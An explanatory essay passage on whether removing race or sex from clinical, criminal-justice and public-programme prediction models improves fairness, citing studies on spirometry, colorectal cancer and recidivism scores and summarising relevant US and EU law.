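The case for removing race is stronger in lung-function testing. Patients blow into a device that measures how much air they can breathe out, and doctors compare the result with the one expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Equations from 2012 also used race and predicted lower values for Black patients, so a low result could count as normal. Newer equations leave out race, and *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* notes that the American Thoracic Society recommended them in 2023.

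The two sets of equations predict respiratory symptoms, hospital admissions, new disease and death about equally well. Leaving out race changed AUROC, or its equivalent for survival data, by −0.008 to 0.011 across these outcomes. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* similarly found that using race did not help explain breathlessness or abnormalities on chest scans.

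An equation that adjusts for race can fit its reference data better without being any better at identifying sick patients. Race seemed useful because it helps predict how much air apparently healthy people breathe out, but doctors want to detect disease. If some of the "healthy" people in the reference data have undetected lung damage, and such damage is more common in one group, adjusting for race makes the damage look normal.

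Although accuracy hardly changed, many decisions would. The table gives projections for the US if race-neutral equations replaced the 2012 ones everywhere.

| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of reduced lung function without obstructed airways | 141% more | 69% fewer |
| Adults eligible for firefighting jobs | 754,000 fewer | 1.27 million more |
| Annual disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

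These changes do not show up in AUROC for two reasons. Changing the standard for a whole group mostly leaves the ranking within that group unchanged. AUROC also averages over every possible cut-off, while a job or a pension depends on only one or a few. At the usual cut-off for abnormal results, the race-neutral equations identified more sick Black patients for most outcomes but also produced more false positives among them. The opposite was true for White and Hispanic patients.

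Counting changed decisions can also exaggerate the effect. On the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants, 89% of the 1,399 candidates would have changed position, but Black and Asian candidates would have waited only 4.3 days less on average.

Many of the larger changes could help or harm the same group. Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025), in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, studied 1,533 children and found that the race-neutral equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many Black children with asthma or its symptoms as the race-specific equation did. This makes further testing more likely. In a separate experiment, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer after seeing race-neutral results. Some patients would therefore avoid dangerous complications, but others would miss a possible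 cure.

The evidence on accuracy therefore supports removing race here, but it doesn't show that the old cut-offs suit every decision. An employer or surgical team may need to choose a new cut-off after changing the equation.

### Race in a model of cancer recurrence

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted whether cancer would return within three years of the start of follow-up in 4,230 patients treated with surgery. They compared a model that omitted race and ethnicity with one that included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage.

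Overall AUROC was 0.75 with or without race. The model without race was worst calibrated for Black patients. Their calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51, meaning that predicted risks were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Including race brought the slope to 1.09 but lowered AUROC for Black patients from 0.79 to 0.76, so the model ranked them by risk slightly less accurately.

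To compare the models as guides to treatment, Khor and colleagues assumed that doctors would offer close follow-up to anyone with a predicted risk above 5%. They calculated the net benefit of doing so, which in its basic form is

net benefit = (share correctly flagged) − (share wrongly flagged) × t/(1 − t)

Here, t is the cut-off. At 5%, the last factor is 1/19, so finding one recurrence is worth 19 unnecessary follow-ups. The table gives net benefit as a percentage of the highest possible value.

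| Group | Recurrences missed, without and with race | Recurrence-free patients flagged, without and with race | Net benefit, without and with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.3%, 7.0% | 65.0%, 74.9% | 72.5%, 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0%, 9.2% | 70.0%, 75.7% | 65.2%, 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0%, 1.6% | 64.4%, 81.9% | 65.7%, 67.5% |
| White | 3.1%, 7.9% | 69.1%, 64.1% | 62.7%, 60.4% |

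Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may worsen predictions and care for minority patients. Their results support this for Hispanic and Asian patients but are mixed for Black patients, for whom predictions were better calibrated with race but net benefit was slightly higher without it.

The differences are also small in numbers of people. Judging by each group's size and recurrence rate, a model that included race would have caught about one more recurrence among Black patients, three more among Hispanic patients and five more among Asian patients, but missed about ten more among White patients. The overall share of missed recurrences was 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it, so including race mostly changed whose recurrences the model missed.

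For Hispanic patients, following up every patient would have given a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than any of the models Khor and colleagues tried. Training a separate model for each group lowered AUROC in every group, and lowered it more for minority patients than for White patients, probably because each group had few cases.

### Race when family history is poorly recorded

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give a stronger example of harm from removal in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern US, 69% of them Black, would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Doctors use family history to predict this cancer, but they only have what patients know and someone records. Black participants were less likely than White ones to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely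 to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although their cancer rate was slightly higher.

A recorded family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for White participants and by only 1.02 for Black participants. A model without race had to use a single figure, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. Including race therefore improved the model by letting it weight family history differently for each group. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that the availability and detail of family history also differed by race in another sample, the records of 522,105 US primary care patients.

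Including race raised overall AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.613, but the model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues selected the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% of those selected were Black using the model without race, compared with 74.4% using the model with race.

The comparison used a test set of about 39,000 people, so roughly 1,600 of the 19,500 places in the high-risk half depended on whether the model used race. If the test set had the same racial mix as the whole sample, the model without race flagged about 48% of Black participants and 55% of White participants, even though Black participants had the higher cancer rate. If a clinic used this list to offer screening, removing race from the model would mean that fewer Black patients were offered it.

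Poor records of family history probably explain only part of this. Among people with no recorded family history, Black participants still had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. If one in ten of these Black participants had an unrecorded family history that raised their odds 1.8 times, the group's average risk would rise by only about 8%, far less than the 38% difference in odds. Zink and colleagues point to other likely causes, including differences in screening, access to care and environment. Better records of family history would help, but probably wouldn't make race uninformative.

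### Sex in predictions of reoffending

Courts face a similar problem when they use scores to predict whether someone will commit another crime. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk.

Suppose 800 men and 200 women have the same age and criminal record, and 45% of the men and 25% of the women will reoffend. A model that does not use sex gives all of them the average risk, 41%, which is 4 percentage points too low for the men and 16 too high for the women. The error is larger for the women because there are fewer of them.

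Accuracy does not reveal this error. Whether or not the model uses sex, the most accurate guess is that nobody in this group will reoffend, which is right 59% of the time. But if a court detains people whose predicted risk exceeds 35%, it will detain all 200 women if the model omits sex and none of them if the model includes it. The men are treated the same either way.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports this pattern in real scores. In Broward County, Florida, women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. Part of the difference could come from biased labels, if police are less likely to arrest women than men for the same conduct.

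In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the sentencing court had violated his rights by relying on a COMPAS score that took his sex into account. The justices rejected the argument, partly because they accepted that using sex made the scores more accurate. Greater accuracy does not settle the moral objection that a man can receive a higher score than a woman with an identical record.

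### Four public programmes

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) found that removing an attribute had inconsistent effects across four problems. They built three of the models with government agencies and the fourth from public crowdfunding data. Each programme could help or inspect only a limited number of people, properties or projects, so the model ranked them and selected those at the top.

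Lamba and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases in which the predicted problem occurred. They measured fairness by equal opportunity, so they compared recall between groups. A group's recall is the share of its actual problem cases that the model selected. When models were trained only for accuracy, recall differed between groups by 30% to 100%.

| Problem | Number selected | Attribute removed | Effect of removal |
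|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people likely to return to jail, Kansas | 500 | Race | Slightly less fair on average |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 | Median income | No effect on fairness or precision |
| Students likely to leave school, El Salvador | 10,000 | Age relative to grade | Somewhat fairer, with a moderate loss of precision |
| School projects likely to go unfunded, US | 1,000 | Poverty level | Somewhat fairer |

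Even in the last two problems, removal did not eliminate the difference in recall. The paper doesn't establish why the effects differed, but the remaining features may explain it. The housing model had 1,657 features, including house prices and census data, from which it could probably infer income. The school model had only 220. Students who are old for their grade have often repeated a year, so age may carry information about dropping out that the other features only partly replaced.

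Lamba and colleagues removed the differences in recall in all four problems, with no appreciable loss of precision, by keeping the attribute and using it to set a separate cut-off for each group. They ranked people within each group, then chose how many to select from each so that recall was equal and the total stayed the same. For example, a programme with 100 places might give 75 to Black people and 25 to White people. They set the number for each group using data from one period and tested it on data from a later one.

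With separate cut-offs, someone can still lose a place to a person in another group whose predicted risk is lower.

### What US and EU law allows

US law treats the same attribute differently in different decisions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from using race or sex to judge applicants, but it lets them use age in a statistically sound credit score, as long as the score does not penalise applicants for being 62 or older.

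A federal rule issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act required healthcare providers that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify clinical tools that use attributes such as race, sex or age and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule did not ban these attributes from clinical tools.

A developer who removes an attribute can still face legal risk. Some US statutes cover disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that doesn't mention a group puts its members at an unjustified disadvantage. An executive order of April 2025 made enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority for federal agencies, but an executive order cannot repeal the statutes.

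In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin or health, with exceptions such as explicit consent and medical care. Age and sex are not among its specially protected data, though discrimination law still applies to them. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

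EU law can forbid the use of an attribute even when it improves predictions. An exception in an EU directive allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in the *Test-Achats* case in 2011.
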